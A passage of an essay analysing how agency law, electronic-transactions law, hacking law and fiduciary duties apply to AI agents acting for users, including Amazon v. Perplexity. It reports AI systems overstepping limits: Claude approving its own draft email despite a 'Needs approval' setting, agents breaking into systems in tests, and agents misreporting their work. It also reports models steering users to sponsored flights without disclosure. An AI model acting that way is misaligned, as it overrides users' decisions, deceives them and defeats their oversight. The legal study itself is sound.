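However, she has to know that the system is on. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved its own actions even when the user had selected "Needs approval". In one test, it created a draft email without asking, and when they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A user who selects "Needs approval" has also decided how she wants the agent to get permission. The agent overrode that decision, even though the inference may have been right and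 a draft email is harmless. They found no way to stop it from doing this except to cut off access to the tool entirely.

Predictions could instead help users write better rules. Yan suggests that a system detect when a user keeps approving messages to the same person and offer her a rule that allows those messages but still requires her approval for new recipients. If the system has inferred the wrong rule, she can reject it before the agent acts on it.

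## How does the law let people authorize acts they cannot foresee?

The law of agency developed to deal with the consequences of people giving each other open-ended tasks, long before they could give them to software. It covers anyone who acts for someone else, such as a lawyer, a company director or an assistant sent to buy stamps. The usual guide in the United States is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which organizes judge-made rules into numbered sections.

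Under section 1.01, an agency relationship begins when one person shows that she wants another to act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees. They consent to the relationship, and neither has to list the acts that will follow. The holiday user could therefore have formed an agency relationship with a human assistant without listing every act her instruction would require.

### What a general instruction covers

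Under section 2.01, the assistant has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, when he does it, that the user wants it done. He must base this belief on what she has said or done. She need not have thought of the act herself, so she can authorize acts that nobody foresaw.

Actual authority is express when the principal names the act and implied when she doesn't. Section 2.02 extends implied authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The legal textbook site Open Casebook gives the example of a car owner who asks someone to repair her brakes. That person can use a half-inch socket without her specific permission, but her request doesn't authorize having a laboratory develop new braking technology.

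Most disputes over authority fall between the clear cases. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who, at 3 p.m., tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then gets on the phone. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to spend the $150, because the job was urgent and the boss set no price limit. They also cite a Texas federal court's holding that authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport.

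Implied authority can also cover contract terms the principal never read. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a dispute over roof shingles whose packaging had contract terms printed on it. Roofers had ordered, opened and installed the shingles for homeowners. The court held that the terms bound the homeowners, because permission to buy shingles included permission to accept the seller's terms. An assistant who books a flight probably has the power to accept the airline's terms.

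The agent would probably also have authority to buy the non-refundable fare to stay within the budget. But if the user had told him that her father was in hospital, he could hardly have believed she wanted a ticket she couldn't cancel. Kolt explains that an agent must work out what the principal would reasonably want, and must sometimes go back and ask. The agent may not use a gap in the instructions for his own benefit. But if the principal deliberately leaves a lot to his discretion, his reasonable choices bind her even when she later regrets them.

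The law therefore doesn't require informed consent to each act. It comes closest when an agent wants to do something that would otherwise be disloyal, such as taking a commission from a hotel. Under section 8.06, the principal's consent then counts only if the agent has disclosed the important facts and the consent concerns a specific act or a type of act that she could expect.

### When the agent goes too far

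Suppose the user privately tells her assistant not to buy any more non-refundable tickets, and he buys one anyway. The travel company knows only that she introduced him as the person who arranges her trips. He had no actual authority, but he may have had apparent authority, which section 2.03 bases on what the other party reasonably believes. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) stresses that this belief must be traceable to something the principal did. Her introduction might meet that requirement, but the assistant's own claim to represent her would not.

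The ticket would then bind her although she had forbidden it. It is hard to call this consent. The law binds her because, as Desai and Riedl point out, principals could otherwise keep the good deals their agents made and disown the bad ones, and nobody could safely deal with an agent. She still has a claim against the assistant, who broke his duty under section 8.09 to stay within his actual authority. Agency law therefore separates what she authorized from what she owes to others.

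The user can also approve an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. DeMott, who oversaw the drafting of the Restatement, describes it in *Ratification* as the principal's one-sided agreement to be bound by what the agent did, with the same effect as if the agent had had authority at the time. The principal needs to know what she is approving, and the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Ratification*, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. If the user learns that her ticket is non-refundable and decides to keep it, she has probably ratified the purchase. Taking the flight would not ratify another act she knew nothing about.

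Ratification is in one way a stricter form of consent than the original instruction, because the user can judge a particular act. But she also has a harder choice. If the agent has already booked a flight, refusing to ratify it may mean a dispute with the airline and no holiday.

### Withdrawing authority, and making it last

Under section 3.10, a principal can usually revoke an agent's authority at any time, even if she agreed not to. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Authority can also end without being revoked. For example, if a hurricane closes the resort, the assistant's authority to book a hotel there ends under section 3.09 once he should realize that she would no longer want one.

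Apparent authority can last longer because, under section 3.11, it continues until the other party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has authority. A travel company that hasn't heard about the assistant's dismissal may therefore still hold the user to a booking. A similar problem arises when a digital token stays valid after a user withdraws permission. Under agency law, she would often bear the loss until she tells the companies involved.

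People who want an agent's authority to last after they can no longer supervise it can use a power of attorney, a document that gives someone authority over matters such as property or medical care. Ordinary authority ends when the agent has notice that the principal has permanently lost the capacity to make the decision, but section 3.08 allows a written document to continue that authority, or to start it when the principal loses capacity.

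A durable power of attorney is among the most open-ended forms of authorization, since the principal may be unable to question or dismiss the agent for years. The law allows it but requires more formality. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute, also requires the document to expressly mention certain powers, such as making gifts or changing who benefits from a life insurance policy, so a broad grant of authority to manage someone's money does not include the power to give it away.

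### Why the law accepts a general yes

The law can leave the details to a human agent because, like a lawyer, he owes duties and has something to lose. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes an agent who may spend $100 on a delivery but spends $150. If the extra spending exceeds his authority, he has to pay the $50 himself. By the same rule, an assistant who spent $3,400 on the holiday when the limit was $3,000 would owe the user $400. An agent can also lose his pay or, in serious cases, owe punitive damages. The user can ask him why he chose a particular hotel, and section 8.11 requires him to make a reasonable effort to tell her things she would want to know.

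Few people would sue an assistant over $400, so the legal threat is partly theoretical for small tasks, but the assistant also wants to keep his job.

The economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues that the law has always relied on people it can hold to account, even when the principal or owner was not human. In an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she traces two thousand years of non-human legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. They all acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents reverse this arrangement because they act without legal status, and sometimes no responsible person can be identified.

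### Software as a tool

An AI agent cannot be the user's agent under section 1.01, because it has no legal capacity to agree to the relationship. It also cannot pay the $400. A comment to section 1.04, which Kolt quotes, states that a computer program cannot act as a principal or an agent, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt points out the words "at present", which leave room for a different rule as technology changes. He also finds that the comment cites only one article in support and none of the earlier scholarship that disagrees.

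If the AI agent is only a tool, the user could be worse off than with a human assistant. When a human assistant exceeds both his actual and his apparent authority, the contract he makes doesn't bind the principal unless she ratifies it or another rule holds her responsible. A tool has no authority to exceed, so its acts count as the user's own.

This harshness has a reason. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, observes that agency law becomes unhelpful just when AI systems act beyond their users' control. If an AI system's unauthorized acts did not bind the user, the other party would normally seek compensation from the agent, which here is software and cannot pay.

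The main US statute on contracts made by software is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can initiate an action or respond to a message without review by a person. The official comments treat an electronic agent as its user's tool, despite the name.

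Section 9 of the Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it resulted from her act, and according to the comments, her acts include what her software does. In the comments' example, a business programs a computer to order goods when its inventory reaches a certain level. The purchase order is attributed to the business, as if an authorized employee had typed it. Section 14 also allows two such programs to make a contract that no human has seen.

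According to the comments, the human intention needed for a contract comes from "the programing and use of the machine". This explanation works well for the inventory system, whose owner decided what to order and when, but less well for the holiday, because the user decided very little in advance and the model chose the rest. In one comment, the drafters anticipated that electronic agents might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

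### Correcting a mistake

Ordinary contract law still applies under the Act, so not every automated contract is enforceable. The Act also protects people who make certain errors. Suppose a shopper types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's automated website. Section 10 lets her escape the order if the site gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She must report it promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. The seller can't remove this protection in its terms.

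However, the rule covers only errors that an individual makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If the shopper correctly asks for 100 and her own AI agent orders 1,000, she did not make the error. Under the comments, this is a system error, and the general law of mistake governs it unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting such errors.

That law is more likely to help if the seller had reason to know that something was wrong. A shop might question a household's order for 1,000 toasters, but an airline has no reason to suspect that a passenger didn't want a cheap non-refundable fare.

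The Act encourages sellers to show a confirmation screen, since a buyer who gets a chance to correct her order loses the special right to cancel it. This is fair if the buyer sees the screen, but an AI agent may read it and click "confirm" without showing it to her, which leaves the agent to catch any error.

### Does agency law fit?

Some scholars would apply agency law to software directly. Kolt quotes John Fischer, who argued in 1997 that a computer used in the same way as a human agent should receive the same legal treatment. Others, such as Anthony Bellia, replied that the resulting relationship would be unrecognizable as one between principal and agent. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that the case for agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous.

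Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens". He thinks its questions about authority, loyalty and information are the right ones to ask about AI agents, though he doubts its remedies. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) also use ideas from agency law to decide when the law should attribute an AI system's conduct to someone and treat it as intentional. They argue that this can serve the same practical purpose as making AI systems legal persons, without giving them that status.

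Desai and Riedl would use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. They accept that a user needs limits on her agent and that a seller needs to know whom it is dealing with, but they think software can often meet these needs better than the threat of a lawsuit. They rely heavily on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. An agent can buy through a shop's API only if the shop accepts the request, and the shop can refuse an order that breaks a limit. They complain that Kolt neglects the third parties who deal with agents and that his proposals are too general to guide engineers.

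Their approach is strongest where code outside the model enforces the limit. It is weaker for agents that click through websites in a browser as a person would, since the shop may not know that it is dealing with an agent. Amazon has sued Perplexity over this kind of shopping. Desai and Riedl also suggest that software has "little room to disobey" a requirement to inform the principal, which is hard to reconcile with the agents that lost instructions or misreported what they had done. And an engineer still has to decide the limit when the user hasn't mentioned one.

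Many laws depend on what a person intended, and in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that people could escape these laws by using software that has no intentions. They would therefore judge AI agents by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. They argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's legal duty. Under this approach, a principal could not escape a contract by saying she didn't know what her AI agent was doing.

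Desai and Riedl accuse Ayres and Balkin of treating software too much like a person, because they would have the law presume that AI programs intend the foreseeable results of what they do. The criticism seems overstated, since Ayres and Balkin insist that the software is never the responsible party. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument, as both sides of this debate would.

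The Air Canada case was easier than the holiday example because the airline had put its own chatbot on its own website. The holiday agent acts for the user, but the provider built it and probably runs it. Ayres and Balkin's approach can hold both the user and the provider responsible. The user is liable to the airline under the contract, and the provider may be liable for careless design or training.

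Courts could also use an objective standard to keep part of the test for actual authority. Nobody knows how to establish what an AI agent believed, but a court could ask what a reasonable assistant with the same instructions and information would have thought the user wanted. The court could then use the answer to decide whether the provider's product had gone beyond what the user authorized, without treating the software as a legal agent.

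### The pre-ticked box

If a human assistant had left the booking site's data-sharing box ticked, he would probably have lacked actual authority to do so, since sharing the user's details was neither necessary nor incidental to booking the holiday.

The site might claim that her assistant had apparent authority, since she had trusted him with her passport number and card. That may be enough for the booking, but it is a weak reason to think she wanted marketing companies to have her details, especially as the site ticked the box itself. Going on the holiday also wouldn't ratify the sharing if she didn't know about it. Her assistant would have broken his duty to stay within his authority, and she could hold him responsible for any loss.

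If a user's AI agent submits a form with a box the site had already ticked, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act probably treats the submission as her act. Section 9 still lets a court consider the circumstances when deciding its effect, so she could argue that the ticked box shows very little about what she agreed to. The Act's special rule on errors wouldn't help her, because her own agent made the mistake. She would have a better argument in Europe, where the GDPR requires consent to be given by a clear affirmative act.

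The user can't recover anything from the software, so she would have to turn to the provider, whose terms may well disclaim responsibility for the agent's mistakes. Ayres and Balkin would compare the provider's design with a safer one, as courts do with defective products. An agent that clears optional data-sharing boxes would cost little more to build and would book the same holiday. The user has a good case on that test if she can find out who received her details and prove that the sharing harmed her.

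## Can a user's consent settle matters for platforms and other people?

A user can let an AI agent use her account at an online shop, but the shop may object to the agent. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over whether the user's permission is enough.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant. If a user tells the Assistant to buy toilet paper on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate the site. The law firm Ropes & Gray stresses in its summary of the case that only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon.

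Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not want such agents in its store. Perplexity chose not to have the Assistant identify itself to the site. According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet designed to evade it.

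Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. In its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon calls Perplexity's conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

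On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. She accepted that the customers had given permission, but held that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a rival social network that used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. The Ninth Circuit held that after Facebook told Power to stop, Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their own data, and Facebook, which stored the data on its servers.

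The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it during Perplexity's appeal, according to Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm. A report on Stockopedia covers the June hearing, where Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

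On August 4, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Since Perplexity's servers did not communicate with Amazon's, the user was the one who accessed Amazon. The judges did not overrule *Power Ventures*. They observed that the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused on whether Power was authorized to do so.

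The judges also worried about users. Amazon's reading of the law could have made customers guilty of conspiracy or of aiding a crime for asking an agent to shop for them, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to undo the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

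The case then went back to the district court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that on September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. Amazon had also just begun to block Muse, a new agent from Meta.

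### Where the software runs

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a user's permission is enough to authorize access, because it found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. *Power Ventures* therefore still applies to companies that do access a site for their users, and they may need the site's permission too.

The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as trespass and negligence. They also said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for customers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* points out that the result might change if a company had more control over its agent, or if the company's servers communicated directly with the site.

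Many agents already work that way. ChatGPT's agent, for example, uses a virtual computer that OpenAI runs. Suppose two customers tell their agents to buy the same toilet paper from the same shop, one through Comet and the other through an agent on its provider's servers. Both have consented to the same thing, but only the second provider might be guilty of hacking. This is a strange way to decide what a customer may let software do for her, though it may be a fair reading of the word "access". It also means that the August ruling may not protect Perplexity for long if Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did more than the judges believed.

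### May a user delegate whatever access she has?

Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. They compare the agent to a browser. In their view, a site should not make access depend on which browser a customer uses, so it should not object to her agent either.

An obvious reply is that sites often forbid customers to share an account with a friend. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend gets something he would otherwise have to pay for, whereas an AI agent was never going to buy a subscription. This answer works well for a newspaper, but it leaves out the agent's provider, which may gain a great deal from standing between Amazon and its customers. It might, for example, earn commissions or learn what people buy.

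Pattison and colleagues would allow some limits on agents' access. Agents would have to identify themselves, and sites would have to disclose how they treat agents. A site could restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, such as server costs, fraud or harm to other people's privacy, and only in the least restrictive way. It could not restrict them just to keep out competitors. Comet would have failed the identification requirement, though an agent has little reason to identify itself to a site that blocks every agent that does.

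Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and to accept a refusal. Its spokesperson compared them to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison is fair to the extent that the agent's provider is running its own business on top of Amazon's, but it is less fair to a customer who uses software to do her own shopping. Amazon also acts as an agent provider itself, since its "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers.

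The customer's consent answers some of Amazon's objections. Amazon argued in court that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. That is mainly a risk to the customer, and she is free to take it. She can't accept a security risk on behalf of Amazon's other customers, or decide that Amazon should pay for extra traffic, though the judges found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing on the evidence they had. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) suggests that Amazon's real objection is to an agent that ignores everything else in the store. If so, Amazon stands to lose money, but shoppers don't owe a shop their attention, so the customer doesn't need Amazon to waive anything.

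*Delegation Rights* treats the same dispute as an economic problem. If platforms control access, they can wait until users and providers have built their routines around a site, then block the agent or demand a share of the gains. Users and providers expect this, so they invest too little. If users control access, providers invest too little in safety, because the platform and other people bear part of the losses a careless agent causes. The paper therefore proposes certifying agents. A site could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was automated, but could still refuse one that failed to meet standards for security, clear authorization and limited use of data.

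The paper supports this with simulations that use assumed values instead of data from real disputes. Certification also requires someone who can tell safe agents from unsafe ones, which may be the hardest part. Still, the model explains why one rule may not suit every site. Letting users decide works better where most of the value comes from what they and their agents do, as it might in shopping, while platform control works better where the main danger is to other people's privacy, as on a private social network.

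### Whose errand was it?

In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, the lawyer Zefang Wu (2026) proposes that courts ask whom an AI agent was acting for instead of where its software runs. When an agent carries out its user's task, courts would presume that the provider inherits the user's permission to use the site. The site could rebut this presumption by showing that the provider used a particular visit for its own purposes.

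Suppose the holiday agent logs in to the user's airline account to book her flight. Under Wu's rule, the agent's provider has the same right as she does to access the account, wherever its servers are. If the provider also copies fares from the account into a database that it sells to travel companies, it is acting outside the task she gave it and could be liable for hacking.

Wu relies on *Oracle v. Rimini Street*. Rimini used automated tools to download Oracle's support files for Oracle's customers, in a way that Oracle's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not break California's hacking law, because the customers were entitled to the files. Wu also relies on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant searched a licence plate database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his access under the federal Act, because he was entitled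 to use the database, even though his department forbade him to use it for that purpose. By analogy, a customer with a valid Amazon account already has access, and Amazon objects only to how she shops.

A site never sees the user's instruction, so it may find it hard to prove that an agent acted outside it. Wu replies that the site can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain further evidence during a lawsuit. That is realistic for Amazon but much less so for a small hotel. An agent may also serve the user and its provider at once, as when it books a hotel because the hotel's owner pays the provider a commission. The booking site would receive the same requests whether or not the commission influenced the choice.

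An agent's mistake may serve neither the user nor the provider. If the agent misreads its instructions and cancels the user's flight, the provider would still be authorized to use the airline's site under Wu's rule, unless the airline could connect the cancellation to some aim of the provider's. That seems right for a law against hacking, since making a mistake is different from breaking in. But it doesn't follow that the user authorized the cancellation. A human assistant who made the same mistake could easily have lacked actual authority to cancel the flight.

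### When the user is the one who acted

The Ninth Circuit protected Perplexity by treating the user as the person who accessed Amazon, which could expose users to liability. In comments alongside McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring its hacking claims against users instead. The judges had worried that Amazon's theory would make users accomplices, but under their own theory, the user would be the one who committed the violation if the access turned out to be unauthorized.

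*Van Buren* makes this unlikely for ordinary shopping, because she has a valid account. But the Supreme Court left open whether limits that appear only in contracts or policies can make access unauthorized. Prosecutors would also have to show that she accessed the site intentionally. Techdirt reports a general view that OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not break the Act when their agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests in 2026, partly because no person had decided to break in. A user whose agent did the same without her knowledge could make a similar argument, which might leave the system's owner with nobody to hold responsible under hacking law.

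Contract law is the more realistic threat. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that unauthorized agents violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Those terms allow Amazon to close the accounts of customers who use agents in this way, although Wu found no sign in the court record that it had closed the account of anyone using the Assistant. Pattison and colleagues report that the head of product at the social network X threatened to ban users who experimented with OpenClaw-style automation.

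Amazon is relying on the kind of largely unread agreement that lets companies collect personal data. Accepting it is still effective consent in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, and a court may well enforce it. A customer who sends an agent to Amazon has therefore agreed both to Amazon's terms and to the agent's acting for her, although the two are incompatible. Her decision to use the agent may count for less in law, even though it is the one she actually thought about.

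Goldman sees no easy answer. If sites could make any method of access unlawful by objecting to it, people would have to check each site's permissions before visiting it. But Amazon had clearly stated its wishes, and site owners need some legal power to keep out attackers.

### People who never agreed to anything

Amazon has lawyers and can block an agent it objects to, but a friend who emails the holiday user about the trip may not know that an agent will read the message.

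The user can't consent for her friend. If other people could waive the friend's right to keep her passport number private, the right wouldn't protect her from anyone who found it inconvenient. In the usual exceptions, such as a parent consenting to a child's operation, one person has special authority over another's affairs. Friends don't have this authority over each other unless they grant it.

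An agent doesn't need permission from everyone it affects, since many of them have no claim to waive. A friend who emails the user is giving the user the message to read, and people have long let secretaries open their post, so an agent that summarizes the email for the user probably doesn't wrong her. She has a stronger complaint if the agent tells a hotel what she wrote about her health, or if the agent's provider keeps the message to train its models.

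Protecting the friend against whatever she could not reasonably have expected gives her less protection than it seems to. If agents come to read most people's email, everyone will expect it, and people's claims could then shrink even though they never agreed to anything.

It can matter a great deal to other people whether a user acts in person or through an agent. A member of an online support group may be happy for other members to read her story, but not for their software to copy it. Pattison and colleagues accept other people's privacy as a reason to restrict agents, and they would let some forums remain for humans only, though they call such cases exceptional and want a concrete justification.

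This is also the best argument for giving platforms a say. The group's members can't inspect each other's agents, but the platform may be able to detect and block them. But a platform that wants to exclude a competitor's agent can also claim to be protecting its members.

### Reading and recording

Recording laws differ on whether one person's consent is enough. Suppose the user's agent records her phone call with a friend, who explains why a medical condition makes flying difficult. US federal law generally allows the recording if one participant consents, unless its purpose is a crime or a tort, so the user's permission would be enough. California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, so the friend would have to agree too.

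Neither the federal rule nor California's lets the user waive her friend's rights, but they differ on what those rights are. A supporter of the federal rule might say that anyone who confides in another person takes the risk that the listener will repeat what was said, so the friend has no claim against a recording. Under California's rule, the friend may take that risk and still object to a permanent copy.

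California also has a law against intercepting communications, and courts applying it have had to decide whether a company that handles a conversation for one participant counts as an eavesdropper. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal court treated a software company that recorded communications for a business as an extension of that business, because it did not use the data for itself. Wu cites this as another case that depends on whom the company was acting for.

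Other courts ask whether the company is capable of using the data for its own purposes, even if it doesn't. A judge applied this stricter test in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), which concerned AI software that Google supplied for customer service calls. The difference matters for AI agents because a provider that processes conversations on its own servers will often be capable of using them. It may have promised the user not to, but the friend isn't party to that promise and may never hear of it.

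Even a provider that counts as an extension of the user has no more freedom than she does. If she needs a friend's consent to record their call, an agent that records it for her needs that consent too. An errand test can show that the agent was faithful to her, but a faithful agent can still wrong her friend.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so the user may keep her friend's address and travel dates without asking. But the exemption doesn't extend to companies that supply the means for such activities. A provider that wants to use the friend's emails to improve its model needs its own legal ground. It can ask for the friend's consent or sometimes rely on a legitimate interest, if the friend's interests don't outweigh it.

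### Contacting and misleading people

An agent also deals with people who have never written to the user. Nobody needs permission to send a hotel a polite question about its rooms, but an agent might send the same question to 200 hotels, and a clerk at each would have to answer it. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent may generate 20 times as much web traffic as a person. The user might not notice the extra work and traffic, because others have to handle them.

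Suppose the agent tells one of these hotels that the user is on her honeymoon, to get a free upgrade. If she told it to say so, she has authorized the lie and is responsible for it, but she can't waive the hotel's own claim not to be deceived. If the agent invented the honeymoon, she may have a complaint against the provider, but the hotel has still given away a better room because of a false statement. Her consent affects who should answer to the hotel, not whether the hotel was wronged.

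## Would fiduciary duties work better than consent?

An agent can follow its instructions exactly and still put someone else's interests first. Suppose the holiday agent finds two similar hotels on the same beach, one for $870 and one for $940. It books the $940 hotel because the owner pays the agent's provider a $60 commission. The booking is within the user's authorization, since she let the agent choose the hotel and the trip still costs less than $3,000. She objects to the agent's reason for choosing that hotel. The law deals with such complaints through fiduciary duties, which are duties to act loyally and carefully in another person's interest.

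### What a fiduciary owes

Lawyers, trustees and company directors are fiduciaries, and so are human agents under agency law. Their duty of loyalty requires them to act for the other person's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Riedl and Desai give the example of a buyer who budgets $10,000 for widgets. Her agent buys them for $9,000, charges her $10,000 and keeps the difference. The buyer has her widgets at a price she was willing to pay, but the agent has breached his duty because the saving belonged to her.

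The duty of care concerns competence and diligence. A travel agent who books a hotel without noticing that it is closed for repairs is careless but not disloyal. If he researches every hotel in town and then picks the one that pays him, he is disloyal despite being thorough.

These duties matter most when one person cannot supervise the other. A principal who could watch and judge every step well could give orders and check the results, but people usually hire agents because they lack the time or expertise. Riedl and Desai quote a comment in the Restatement that the duty of loyalty "makes it unnecessary" to spell out everything an agent may and may not do. The holiday user, who never thought to forbid commissions, would not have needed to with a loyal agent.

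In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) describes a fiduciary as someone who has power over another person's interests and has undertaken, expressly or by implication, to act in that person's interest. The other person must also reasonably rely on that undertaking. Power alone is not enough, since employers have a great deal of power over their employees without owing them a fiduciary's loyalty.

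### From personal data to AI agents

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that the law treat many online companies as "information fiduciaries". People tell doctors and lawyers sensitive things that could be used against them, so the law requires these professionals to be loyal. Balkin argued that people depend on online companies in a similar way, though he thought the companies' duties should be narrower than a doctor's. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, who have also criticized digital consent, later proposed a duty of loyalty for privacy law that would forbid companies from processing data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

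Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman applied fiduciary duties to AI in 2023. They set out a procedure in which a designer identifies whom the system serves, works out what is in those people's best interests, and then builds and audits the system for loyalty and care. They presented this partly as a remedy for the gaps in people's consent to complex systems.

Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have neglected loyalty. AI companies commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a model could meet these standards, as companies usually understand them, and still be disloyal. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, but buys from the more expensive seller because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for and may never learn about the lower price.

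Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organization, is trying to build agents that avoid this. Its research project with Stanford University, described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*, develops prototypes. Greenwood's *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* gives the example of a man who needs a dishwasher. A loyal agent would compare the machines by his own criteria instead of favoring those that sellers have paid to promote.

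### Who would owe the duty

Software can't usefully owe a fiduciary duty, because it has no money to pay for a breach. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) would therefore place the duty on the company that trained the model and the company that offers the agent to users. They doubt that courts will impose this duty through agency law alone, since an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent, and users do not control these companies. They want Congress to create it by statute for AI agents that act with a user's delegated authority, starting with fields such as health care and finance.

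Lange thinks the relationship between provider and user is already fiduciary in many cases. In his view, a provider that designs an assistant to seem attentive to the user's interests and invites her to rely on it has undertaken to serve those interests, even if its terms of service deny this. His argument is stronger for an assistant that someone has used for months and told a good deal about herself than for a tool she uses once to book a hotel. Each company would be responsible for what it controls, such as setting the model's training objectives or monitoring and updating the service. Lange leaves open who, if anyone, would owe a duty to a user who runs a freely available model on her own computer.

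In the hotel case, the provider would breach its duty of loyalty by letting the commission influence the agent's choice. Genasci Smith and colleagues give almost the same example, an agent that books a more expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones. But a breach does not always require a loss. Under section 8.02 of the Restatement, a human agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business unless the principal consents. A travel agent who secretly took $60 from a hotel would break this rule even if that hotel was the cheapest and best in town. This helps the user considerably, because she would otherwise have to prove that a better hotel was available that week.

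### Do AI agents steer their users?

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do when a company's interests conflict with the user's. They told 23 models to act as assistants on a flight-booking site that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much.

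Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. In another test, the user had already chosen an airline that did not pay commission. Claude 4.5 Opus sometimes suggested a sponsored flight anyway, and in 98% of those cases it did not disclose the sponsorship.

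The results show that a mild instruction the user never sees is enough to change what many models recommend. But a chatbot on a booking site resembles a shop assistant, and few people expect a shop assistant to recommend a rival's cheaper product. An agent the user hired herself might not behave this way. Models released since then may also respond differently.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment with two older OpenAI models from the original study and added ten open models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in 53.0%. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero, respectively.

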